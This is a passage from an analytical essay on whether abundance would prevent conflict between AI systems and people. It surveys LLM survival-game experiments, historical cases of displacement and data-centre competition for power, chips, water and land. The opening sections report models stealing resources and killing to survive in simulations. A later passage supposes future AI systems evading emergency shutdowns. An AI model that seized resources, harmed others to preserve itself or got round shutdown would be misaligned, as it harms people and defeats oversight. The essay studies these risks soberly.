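A second test gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other human 100. Chen and colleagues recorded only the robot's plan for the first day, ten times per model. DeepSeek-R1's plans now contained 17 thefts, and o4-mini's contained two. Adding instructions to behave ethically eliminated all violations. The town had 110 units of food, compared with 45 in the first test, so theft appeared when there was more food in total but the robot owned none of it. The tests also differ in that the first recorded actions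 and the second only plans. Even so, the result fits the distinction between the total amount of food and who owns it.

Abundance might also fail to prevent conflict if agents care about their rank, because only one member of a group can be the richest, however rich the group becomes. A direct test would give every agent more than it could use and then reward only the one with the most, but none of these experiments does this. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) has the nearest design. It studies how language models weigh their own payoff against inequality and damage to a shared resource, using games of up to five rounds in which a model and a scripted partner can start with different sums of money. This could show whether a model dislikes having less than its partner, but a model could dislike inequality without wanting to come first.

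### How much the games can show

A language model may behave selfishly in a game because the prompt suggests that kind of character. Its training data includes many human stories that begin with a similar situation and end in violence. DECIDE-SIM tells agents that survival is their primary goal. *Survival Games* calls food a zero-sum game, makes avoiding death the top priority and says that characters can rob each other. Masumori and Ikegami avoid stating a goal, but their prompt says that agents can die and can "attack and kill" others for energy.

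Wording can also matter more than supply. Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would expel them from the group. On the lake that couldn't feed everyone, 34 percent of votes accepted the law. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. Rehm also varied the ballot's wording for a law that would remove a member. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55 percent when the ballot named nobody and the removal would happen later. Results this unstable are poor evidence of a model's preferences. They still matter for safety, because a company that deploys agents also writes their prompts, and might tell them to keep themselves running.

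The models have nothing real at stake either. People in laboratory games usually keep the money they win, but a model that starves in a simulation is unchanged afterwards, so its behaviour might be better or worse if taking a resource had lasting benefits. Some models also do not consistently act to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to stay alive in half of Masumori and Ikegami's trials, but when they told it to fetch treasure from beyond lethal poison, it walked into the poison every time.

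The arguments for conflict are mainly about systems that pursue open-ended goals for years and grow stronger than people, but Masumori and Ikegami's agents remember only three steps, and DECIDE-SIM ends after 13 turns. The agents in these games also mostly have equal powers, so none has to fear that a rival will grow strong enough to abandon a deal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) is an exception. Its simulation, SovSim, gives one agent the right to take everything left in the shared pool. Even the 2026 studies rely largely on small, cheap models, and stronger ones might plan well enough to preserve a shared resource or to take it over.

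## Historical cases of displacement and shared growth

Unlike simulated agents, which lose nothing when they starve, people and animals have suffered real losses when something more productive took their livelihoods. In other historical cases, nearly everyone gained from growth.

### Horses after the tractor

The most familiar comparison is between workers and horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the economist Wassily Leontief used it in 1966 to illustrate how he expected technology to affect workers. In 1910, after decades of rapid invention, horses were still indispensable on farms, in transport and in war. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85 percent.

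Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, trace what happened to the land that had fed American draft animals. A mature farm horse ate the harvest of about three acres a year. Horses and mules used 93 million acres of cropland at the peak in 1915 and 5 million by 1960. Farmers also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that draft animals had used around 1910, chiefly for dairy cows and beef cattle.

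Tractors run on fuel, so they didn't outbid horses for the land that grew horse feed. The freed land went to feeding people, and the extra output almost certainly lowered crop prices. Farmers replaced their horses even though feed was probably getting cheaper, because a tractor did more work for the money spent on its upkeep. Horses also took time to look after, and by 1944 farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year on this than they had around 1920. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI systems would outbid people for land, and better evidence that owners stop paying for the upkeep of something whose work is no longer worth the expense.

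The decline took decades, partly because farmers already owned their horses. A farmer might keep working an old team and buy a tractor only when the team needed replacing. Olmstead and Rhode, who analyse the change this way, conclude that the shift to tractors was much faster than historians had thought. If employers behave similarly, employment could stay high for some time after firms stop wanting new recruits.

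Horses could not own the land that fed them, and people decided how many foals to breed. The Horse Association of America campaigned against the tractor, but it represented people who made money from horses. Once horses stopped being profitable, they had no savings to live on and no political power.

Farm workers had more options. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million workers, about a quarter of remaining farm employment. Many displaced workers found jobs in towns. Farmers who stayed pressed the government for help when prices fell, and got it. But the cotton programme of 1933 paid landowners to leave land idle, and many kept the money and evicted their sharecroppers, few of whom could vote.

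In 1982, American unemployment passed 10 percent after rising from one business cycle to the next, and Leontief's warning seemed to be coming true. The upward trend then ended, but this counts against his timing more than his argument, since horses also had plenty of work until shortly before they became obsolete.

### The escape from Malthusian dynamics

The best historical evidence for shared growth is the Industrial Revolution, when, in Korinek's account, labour replaced land as the economy's bottleneck. The change can be expressed in growth rates. Suppose land receives a share α of output, and capital, where there is any, grows in step with labour. If technology improves at a rate g and the population grows at a rate n, income per person grows at roughly

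g − αn

Britain's population grew by about 1.3 percent a year in the nineteenth century, from 10.5 million to 37 million. Technology would have had to improve by 0.65 percent a year to keep living standards constant if land had received half of output, but by only 0.13 percent if land had received a tenth. Industrialisation therefore helped both by making technology improve faster and by making land less important. Later, as families grew richer, they chose to have fewer children, which slowed population growth.

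Wages lagged behind output early in Britain's Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. These figures suggest that the gains went mostly to the owners of capital for the first sixty years and that workers shared in them later. A worker born in 1780 probably died before wages began to grow faster than output.

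Workers can also gain when labour is scarce, even without economic growth. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed between a third and a half of England's people, and total output fell. Over the following century, real wages roughly doubled, although Parliament had passed a law to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, where workers were scarce too, landlords eventually responded by tying peasants to the land and demanding more unpaid labour. Workers benefit from being scarce only if they are free to leave for a better offer.

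By the end of the nineteenth century, Britain imported most of its wheat, much of it grown on North American land that settlers had taken from its earlier inhabitants. This dispossession was part of the reason British workers were no longer limited to the food that Britain's own farmland could produce.

The case gives little reassurance about full automation, because machines would then do the work and labour would be scarce only if machines were scarce. Human families also chose to have fewer children as they became richer, but greater wealth wouldn't slow the growth in the number of machines unless their owners or designers had a reason to limit it.

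### The Highland Clearances

From about 1760 to 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands removed many of their tenants to make room for sheep. The best-known clearances took place on the Sutherland estate. The historian T. M. Devine estimates that the owners' agents moved 6,000 to 10,000 people from its inland valleys to the coast between 1807 and 1821. In *Capital*, Karl Marx put the number at 15,000 and claimed that 131,000 sheep had replaced them.

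Many families believed that generations of occupation gave them a right to stay. But in law, most rented from year to year or on short leases, so a landlord could replace them with a tenant who paid more.

Replacing tenants with sheep could increase total output and still ruin the tenants, as a made-up example shows. Forty families in a valley produce 400 a year, live on 350 and pay 50 in rent. A sheep farmer would produce only 250 but has costs of 100, so he can pay 150. The landlord triples the rent by switching to sheep. If the families move to the coast and earn 200 from fishing and small plots, total output rises from 400 to 450, but their own income falls from 350 to 200. The landlord could compensate them only in part, since the extra 100 in rent is less than the 150 they lose. The landlord would have switched even if the families had found no work, which would have reduced total output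 to 250.

The Sutherland clearances led to poverty and emigration, but the county's population still grew from about 23,000 in 1801 to more than 25,000 in 1831. Landlords elsewhere in the Highlands at first wanted to keep their tenants because they profited from the tenants' work burning kelp, a seaweed, to make an ingredient of soap and glass. Some of these landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the price of kelp collapsed and blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846, many landlords paid their tenants' fares to leave.

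The tenants eventually gained some protection through politics. Parliament extended the vote to many of them in 1884, and they elected several of their own candidates the following year. In 1886 a new law gave small tenants secure tenure and set up a commission to fix fair rents, but it didn't return land to those whom landlords had already evicted.

Sheep displaced people because their owners could pay more for the land, not because the sheep wanted it. This closely parallels competition between people who own AI systems and people who own nothing.

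### Famine where food was available

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied a more extreme result of being outbid, the Bengal famine of 1943, in which perhaps three million people died. Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply that year was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 percent above its level in 1941, when there was no famine.

He attributed the deaths to a collapse in what he called entitlements, meaning the food that people could legally obtain by growing it, working for it, buying it or receiving it from the state. Wartime spending had given some people much more money, and the price of rice nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while farm wages rose far less. Suppose a labourer earns 10 a week and rice costs 2 a kilogram, so the wage buys 5 kilograms. If the price triples and the wage rises by a quarter,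 the new wage buys only about 2 kilograms.

Landless labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen suffered most. Peasants who grew their own rice did better, and many workers in Calcutta received subsidised food because the authorities considered their jobs important to the war. Whether people who depended on the market ate or starved therefore depended on whether their work was in demand.

Some historians think Sen underestimated the shortage. The harvest statistics were unreliable, and a fungal disease had damaged the rice crop of late 1942. Bengal had also lost its imports from Burma after Japan occupied that country. But Sen's argument doesn't depend on this case alone. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, although it produced more rice per person that year than in the years just before and after. Floods had put rural labourers out of work, and they couldn't afford food even before the damaged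 crop was due for harvest.

Sen also argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democracy with a relatively free press, because a government that has to win elections has a strong reason to prevent one. During a drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed nearly five million people on public works at the peak, which gave them wages to buy food. The effect of elections is hard to separate from that of a capable administration, but the public works were effective because they restored people's ability to buy food, not just the food supply.

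The Bengal famine comes closest to what Korinek and Stiglitz fear from AI systems that bid for land and energy. In Bengal, though, rice prices fell again within a couple of years. If machines kept multiplying, their demand for energy or land might never fall, and people would need a permanent income instead of temporary relief.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

The famine victims Sen studied starved without taking much food by force. Colombia's civil war allows a more direct test of whether wealth reduces conflict. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, when left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government fought one another. They used a database of more than 21,000 violent incidents, which drew on 25 newspapers and reports from Catholic priests in remote areas.

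They compared how violence changed in places that produced a lot of a commodity with how it changed elsewhere as the price moved. In simplified form, they estimated

violence = place + year + b × (coffee area × coffee price) + c × (oil output × oil price)

The "place" term removes lasting differences between municipalities, and the "year" term removes changes that affected the whole country. If b is negative, a fall in the coffee price raises violence more where farmers grow more coffee.

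Colombia exports so much coffee that violence there could raise the world price by reducing supply. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the price movements they could predict from exports by Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia, and they predicted how much land each municipality used for coffee from its rainfall and temperature. Colombia exports too little oil to affect the world oil price, so they used that price directly.

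The coffee price roughly halved between 1997 and 2003, and the oil price nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005. (Dube and Vargas describe these changes as 68 and 137 percent, but those figures are differences in logarithms.) Compared with municipalities that didn't produce the commodity, they found the following changes:

| Type of violence | Coffee price halves | Oil price quadruples |
|---|---|---|
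| Guerrilla attacks | 18% more | No clear effect |
| Paramilitary attacks | 31% more | 14% more |
| Clashes between armed groups | 22% more | No clear effect |
| Deaths | 14% more | No clear effect |

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Dube and Vargas calculate the percentages by dividing the estimated effect by the number of years over which the price moved. But they already count attacks per year, so their coefficients seem to imply a much larger effect. At the bottom of the coffee slump, the average coffee municipality would have had about 0.63 extra guerrilla attacks a year, compared with an average of 0.49 across all municipalities. However, their 2008 draft of *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* put the increases from the coffee slump at only 4 to 8 percent.

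### Why coffee and oil had opposite effects

Colombian coffee grows on steep hillsides, where people have to pick it by hand, so higher coffee prices mean more work and better pay. One estimate is that the slump in coffee prices cut wages in the average coffee municipality by about a third relative to other places, and hours by about a quarter, though the wage estimate is only weakly significant. Armed groups recruited from the same rural workers. Some paid more than the minimum wage, and others offered food and clothing, so joining became more attractive when farm work paid less, which is known as the opportunity-cost effect.

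Oil employs few people, and its price had no clear effect on local wages or hours. But municipalities receive royalties in proportion to the value of the oil they produce, and armed groups could steal this money. In one municipality, paramilitaries forced officials to give public contracts to particular firms and took 30 percent of the contracts' value. They also drilled so many holes in the main pipeline that people called it the flute. When the oil price rose, municipal revenue rose and paramilitaries kidnapped more politicians and community leaders, a pattern economists call the rapacity effect.

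The 2008 draft combines both effects in a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. People choose between working and joining an armed group that steals a share of all income. They keep switching until both pay the same, which happens when

(S ÷ F) × (R/w + L) = 1

Here F is the number of fighters, S is the share of income they steal, R is the total income from capital, w is the wage and L is the number of people. For illustration, take 100 people and suppose that four fighters can steal 2 percent of income and nine can steal 3 percent, so that S is √F ÷ 100:

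| Change | Capital income ÷ wage | Fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4 |
| Wages double | 50 | 2.25 |
| Capital income doubles | 200 | 9 |
| Both double | 100 | 4 |

In the last row the economy is twice as rich but has the same number of fighters, so in this model wealth reduces conflict only if wages rise faster than the income from capital. Automation would increase conflict. If it tripled capital income and left wages unchanged, the number of fighters would rise to 16. But the model leaves out the guards and police a richer society could pay for. Alaska, which pays part of its oil income to residents as a dividend, shows that oil wealth doesn't have to attract armed groups.

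Dube and Vargas also tested other explanations. Satellite images showed no greater increase in coca, the plant used to make cocaine, in coffee areas than elsewhere, which suggests that the violence didn't come from farmers switching to coca and attracting the drug trade. Massacres by paramilitaries also rose in oil towns, which doesn't seem to fit the idea that the towns were hiring them for protection. Four other crops and two other minerals showed the same opposing pattern, though with less reliable data. Armed groups may have moved between municipalities, so the study can't show how much the price changes altered violence in Colombia as a whole.

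### Evidence from other countries

By 2020 more than 350 studies had examined commodities and civil conflict, with contradictory results. Bazzi and Blattman found in 2014 that price shocks didn't start new conflicts, even in countries at high risk. *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combined 88 estimates from 46 studies that used price changes beyond local control.

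On average, higher prices had no effect on conflict, but the effect varied by commodity. As in Colombia, higher farm prices reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it. Higher prices for minerals that people dig by hand, such as diamonds from riverbeds, also increased conflict slightly. Such mining employs many people, but armed groups can easily steal what it produces.

The oil result is the more reliable of the two main findings because the oil studies agree closely. The farm result is clear only as an average across the studies Blair and colleagues collected. When they allowed the true effect to differ between places, which is necessary for predicting the effect somewhere new, the estimate shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

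Some of these differences between places support the explanation. Crost and Felter found that higher banana prices increased conflict where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small farms did. Since the crop was the same, the effect seems to have depended on how much of the money reached workers and small farmers.

### What the cases have in common

Comparisons within a single economy are the most informative, because total output is the same for everyone in it. As tractors made American farming more productive, farmers received subsidies while many sharecroppers lost their homes. In Bengal, peasants with rice fields mostly survived the same year that landless labourers starved. Highland landlords and tenants fared differently in the same wool boom. In each case, a person's fate depended less on how much the economy produced than on what they owned, whether anyone needed their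 work, and whether the government had to listen to them.

Five cases can't establish this as a law, partly because they were chosen to illustrate the point, and other cases fit it less well. Workers in South Korea and Taiwan gained enormously from growth under authoritarian governments, so a political voice isn't always necessary if employers need workers. Ownership isn't always sufficient. The Cherokee held their land in the south-eastern United States under treaties, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia had no authority over it, but the federal government forced them to leave a few years later, and thousands died.

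The three advantages also tend to go together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters most. There are eight possible combinations of them, more than the number of cases. Causation may run in both directions. British workers gained the vote partly because they had become more prosperous and better organised, and then used the vote to become more prosperous still.

### If the rival were an AI system

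In all the human cases, the stronger side still needed some people. Landlords needed shepherds and soldiers, and Colombian armed groups needed recruits, so better-paid farm work could weaken those groups. If an armed group used machines instead of recruits, higher local wages would no longer reduce violence, but more valuable resources to seize might still attract it. The coffee result would be of little use for predicting such a conflict, and the oil result would be more relevant.

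People would start from a much stronger position than horses or Highland tenants did. They own nearly everything, write the laws and control the police, and they could use these advantages before machines became able to replace them. As long as people own the AI systems, history is a fairly good guide, because the conflict is still between people with property and people without it. It is a much worse guide to AI systems that act for their own ends, because tractors had no goals of their own and no landlord or army has ever been able to copy itself.

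Displacement by AI systems could also be faster. The tractor took about forty years to replace the horse, and Highland tenants waited most of a century for secure tenure. If AI systems displaced people within a decade, a political remedy as slow as the tenants' would arrive after most of the losses. But governments can act quickly when they have to, as Maharashtra's did, and they could pass laws on ownership or income support before anyone lost their work.

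## Competition in today's markets for power, chips, water and land

Data-centre owners already compete with other buyers for electricity, memory chips, water and land, so the effect on those buyers can be measured. Because prices also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, this requires knowing how much of each resource data centres use, how much its price has changed, and how much of that change they caused. Most figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store photographs and stream films, so they overstate the effect of AI alone.

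### How expected demand becomes a household bill

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, up from 1.9 percent in 2018, and might use 7 to 12 percent by 2028. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, they used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023.

Virginia belongs to the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM has one market for electricity and another for capacity, meaning a promise to have power available when demand peaks. The capacity market turns a forecast into a bill in four steps:

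1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year, including demand from data centres that nobody has built yet, and adds a reserve.
2. Owners of power stations offer capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first.
3. The most expensive offer that PJM needs sets the price for all of them.
4. Electricity suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand, and recover the money through bills.

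Because of the third step, a small increase in demand can raise the total bill sharply. Suppose PJM needs 100 units of capacity and can get them for 30 each. If the forecast rises to 105 and the last few units cost 270, the total bill goes from 3,000 to 28,350. Nearly all the extra money goes to the owners of existing power stations, just as rent goes to landowners in the growth models with fixed land.

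A megawatt of capacity in PJM cost $28.92 a day for the year from June 2024 and $269.92 a day for the year after, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026). A household that adds 3 kilowatts to peak demand would have paid about $2.60 a month at the first price and $24.30 at the second. Theenergynewsbeat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* reports that New Jersey's utility board announced similar increases in June 2025, between $22.67 and $28.02 a month, and blamed them mainly on PJM's capacity market. The effect differs from state to state because utilities and state commissions decide how to pass wholesale costs on to households.

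### How much of the increase data centres caused

PJM has an independent market monitor, a firm called Monitoring Analytics, which estimates what each auction would have cost without existing and expected data centres. Press reports by RTO Insider and Utility Dive (2026) give its results for four auctions:

| Year from June | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Due to data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
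| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The four amounts add up to $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges. The last three auctions all reached a price cap, which limited how much extra demand could add to the bill, so the falling share doesn't mean that data centres are becoming less important. Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* cites a PJM simulation in which the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap. The monitor's estimate implies that it would have cost $10.1 billion without data centres, in which case they would have accounted for about two-thirds of the uncapped total.

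Most of this money pays for capacity to serve data centres that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the third auction relates to data centres that weren't yet built but might open in time. This demand is hard to forecast, partly because developers may never use most of the connections they have requested for data centres.

In November 2026, consumer advocates from five states asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, to postpone December's auction. The monitor had warned that the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion of data-centre costs (Hall, 2026, *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms*). PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the cap would stop prices from rising above their current level (Phillips,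 *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). Power stations take years to build, so PJM has to buy ahead, but if the forecast is too high, households pay for a mistake that data-centre developers helped to cause.

Capacity is only one part of the price of electricity. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total wholesale cost at $116.53 per megawatt-hour for January to July 2026. Data centres added $10.48 of that, or 9 percent, through capacity charges. A household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $8 more each month if suppliers passed this on in full.

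The wholesale cost rose by $36.96 from $79.57 a year earlier. Data centres caused at most 28 percent of that rise through capacity charges, and probably less, because they had already made capacity more expensive in June and July 2025. Almost two-thirds of the rise came from the price of electricity itself. In the first half of the year, the largest reason for this was the penalty prices that PJM applies when transmission lines are overloaded, followed by fuel. Many of the overloads happened during a winter storm in January, and Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM triggered most of the penalties incorrectly.

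Data centres may also have caused some of the increase in electricity prices. Lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley", for example, were overloaded for several hours on 26 May. The monitor's 9 percent excludes any such effects on energy and transmission, so the full effect is probably larger.

### Why growing demand can also lower prices

A national study seems to contradict the monitor. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in average inflation-adjusted electricity prices across 48 states between 2019 and 2024. After allowing for other influences, such as natural gas prices, rooftop solar and the cost of wildfires in California, the study found that a 10 percent increase in a state's electricity use was associated with a price reduction of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

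The likely reason is that much of the price pays for poles, wires and other equipment whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity flows through it. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours. That is $60 per megawatt-hour, and if fuel and other running costs add $40, the price is $100. If sales grow by 10 percent and the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed costs fall to $54.55 per megawatt-hour and the price to $94.55. The reduction is about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, close to what Wiser and colleagues found.

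If the extra demand also makes capacity more expensive for every customer by $10.48, the amount the monitor found in PJM, the price rises to $105.03. In this example, growth lowers the price only if it adds less than $5.45 per megawatt-hour to other costs. A grid with spare power stations can meet that condition, but PJM has run short of them.

The two findings also cover different periods. Wiser and colleagues used data up to 2024, and PJM's expensive capacity charges began in June 2025. Before then, American electricity prices had risen 23 percent in five years, roughly in line with inflation, and in 31 states they had fallen in real terms.

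A lower average price doesn't necessarily mean that households pay less. Suppose households buy 100 units of electricity at 16 cents each, and a new data centre buys 10 units at 8 cents. The average price falls to 15.3 cents, although households still pay 16 cents. When Wiser and colleagues looked only at household prices, the effect of demand growth was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They note that commercial customers led the growth in demand, and that utilities have tended to divide up costs in ways that favour large customers.

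Prices might also partly determine demand, because companies prefer to build data centres where power is cheap. Wiser and colleagues think this matters little over five years, since customers in general respond weakly to price. Their reasoning is more convincing for existing homes and shops than for a new data centre, whose owner can choose between states. In a later presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025) concluded that the effect of data centres on prices "could go either way".

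### Memory chips

Households may have lost more to data centres in the market for memory chips. Phones, laptops and servers all use working memory called DRAM, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of it. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a version made of stacked DRAM chips. According to Micron, it takes about three times as much factory capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory. When manufacturers switch existing capacity to it, they therefore lose about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for every gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory they gain.

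In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory chips to OpenAI's Stargate data centres, which might need up to 900,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month. Press estimates put this at around 40 percent of the world's DRAM production. Like the forecasts in PJM's auctions, these were plans for future purchases. In December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

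Memory prices rose quickly. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected the contract price of ordinary DRAM to almost double in one quarter. The effect on consumers is easiest to see in cheap devices, because memory makes up more of their cost. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 in December 2025, then to $205 in February 2026. It attributed the increases to the cost of memory, which it blamed on AI data centres competing for factory capacity.

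No market monitor has estimated how much memory would have cost without AI. Manufacturers had cut production and investment after heavy losses in 2023, which would have left less spare capacity for any surge in demand. Some buyers also stockpiled chips once prices began to rise. Still, the switch to high-bandwidth memory directly reduced the supply for other devices, so AI was probably the main cause of the price increase.

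Consumers also seem likely to end up with fewer devices as well as more expensive ones. In February 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that smartphone sales would fall by about 13 percent that year, with the cheapest phones worst affected. This is a clear case of data centre operators outbidding consumers, though it is far less serious than losing heat or food, because a household can keep an old phone for another year.

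New factories will take years to relieve the shortage. In December 2025 Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026, and planned to start production at a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that he expected no relief until 2028. Both forecasts come from the industry, and memory manufacturers benefit if customers believe they should sign long contracts now. Past shortages have often ended in a glut, because several companies expanded at once.

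### Water

Data centres' water use looks very different at national and local scales. The Berkeley researchers estimated that American data centres used 66 billion litres directly in 2023, mostly to cool their equipment. The country's public water systems supply that much in about eleven hours. Power stations used roughly another 800 billion litres to generate the data centres' electricity, so the choice of power source can affect total water use more than the cooling system does.

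In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used 29 percent of the city's water in 2021. Because water is expensive to move over long distances, data centres can strain a city's supply even if they use little of the country's water overall. Heavy use in one city is still poor evidence of a national shortage.

Price changes are a poor measure of competition for water, because cities usually set water charges to cover the cost of pipes and treatment, not to match supply with demand. A shortage is therefore more likely to lead to restrictions or new construction than to a sudden price rise. If the city builds, it matters who pays. In The Dalles, Google agreed to spend $28.5 million on expanding the water system.

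Companies can also use less water by choosing sealed cooling systems over evaporative ones, but sealed systems often need more electricity. A rule that protects a town's wells could therefore add to demand on the regional grid.

### Land

Data centres themselves occupy very little land. OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1.2 gigawatts on roughly 1,000 acres. At 1,000 acres per gigawatt, slightly more than in Abilene, 100 gigawatts of new data centres would take up 100,000 acres, or about 0.01 percent of American farmland.

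Powering data centres with solar could take far more land than the data centres themselves. Solar farms on PJM's grid produced 21.4 percent of their maximum output in the first half of 2026, Utility Dive reports. At that rate, and at about six acres per megawatt of panels, supplying 100 gigawatts around the clock would take about 2.8 million acres, before storage losses. That is only 0.3 percent of farmland, but it is 28 times the area of the data centres. Gas or nuclear power would need much less land.

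Data centre developers can outbid almost anyone else for local land, including builders of ordinary housing. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they have paid more than $2 million an acre for suitable sites, whereas American farmland cost an average of about $4,350 an acre in 2025. It is hard to say how much data centres have raised home prices there, because Loudoun is a wealthy suburb of Washington where land was already expensive.

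Local governments receive some of the gain through taxes. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in counties where the industry was well established. A tenant there may pay higher rent but benefit from better schools or lower taxes, so land prices alone overstate the tenant's loss.

### How slowly supply has responded

High prices in PJM have so far attracted little of the new supply they are meant to encourage. Phillips reports that the July 2026 auction brought in 525 megawatts of new power stations and upgrades. PJM was still 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed for reliability, more than ten times the new supply. The shortfall in the previous auction was 6,517 megawatts, which PJM attributed to a surge in data-centre demand combined with problems in global supply chains.

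The State of New Jersey gives two further reasons. Obstacles outside the market prevent companies from building fast enough, and investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centres will open or how PJM will change its rules. The price cap may add to this hesitation because it reduces what a new power station can earn, though it also saves customers billions of dollars a year.

PJM expects peak summer demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, or about 4 percent a year. This is much slower than the 30 percent growth in the earlier examples. If a grid struggles to keep up with 4 percent, an economy of rapidly multiplying machines would probably face severe shortages long before it neared any physical limit on energy.

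PJM now plans a one-off purchase to fill the gap, with contracts of up to 15 years for new supply that starts by June 2032. According to theenergynewsbeat, buying the full amount could cost at most about $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting any income the new power stations earned from PJM's regular auctions. FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, mainly because of doubts about who would pay. PJM had intended to spread the cost over all customers in each area, but its revised October plan would divide it according to the growth in large users' demand.

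How PJM divides such costs matters a great deal to households. Maryland has few of the data centres driving demand, but its official consumer advocate calculated that the original plan could have added up to $10.63 a month to household bills in one part of the state and 39 cents in another.

### New rules for large users

Several states have tried to make data centres bear more of the risk they create. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. The drop suggests that many requests had been speculative, and supports the monitor's doubts about PJM's forecasts.

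Texas, which has its own grid, passed a law in June 2025 covering new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. They must help pay for their grid connection, disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere, and accept being cut off in an emergency. Households therefore keep their power in an emergency even if a data centre would pay more for it.

Technology companies have also made promises. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In March, seven companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power stations and grid upgrades they need. A company can keep such a promise and still make electricity more expensive for other people. If it builds a gas power station, it pays for its own turbine and gas, but buying them raises their price for everyone else.

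Some places have temporarily stopped approving data centres. St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents worried about their groundwater. A ban can protect a local resource such as a well or a field, but it does much less to limit electricity bills, because the developer may build in the next county and draw on the same grid.

The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, has argued for a separate capacity auction for data centres. This would protect other customers from the price effect as well as the direct cost, because data centres' bids would no longer set the price households pay. It would in effect reserve existing power stations for existing customers. Data centres might then have to wait years for new power stations, and some would probably move to places with weaker rules.

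### Firms as buyers

The buyers in these markets are firms, which cancel a data centre if power becomes too expensive or their customers lose interest. PJM's price cap has held because power-station owners and data-centre companies accept FERC's authority. Today's prices are therefore weak evidence of how AI systems acting for their own ends would compete. Such systems might not need customers, and they might look for ways around a price cap or an emergency shutdown.

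People can also make more of the things now in short supply. Capacity prices rose because there were too few power stations, and memory prices because there were too few factories, not because the world had run out of energy or silicon. Prices after the new power stations and factories open will be better evidence about the long run. If they fall while AI keeps growing, the shortages were mostly due to the time it takes to build. If demand absorbs the new supply and prices stay high, the models in which machines multiply faster than their resources will look more realistic.

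## Taxes, shared ownership and reserved resources

Special tariffs can stop households from paying for a data centre's power station, but they don't provide an income to people whose work has lost its value. The abundance argument assumes, as its second premise, that governments or owners can reallocate the gains to these people. Whether that is possible depends on what governments tax and whether anyone can make the owners pay.

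### Taxing what nobody can make more of

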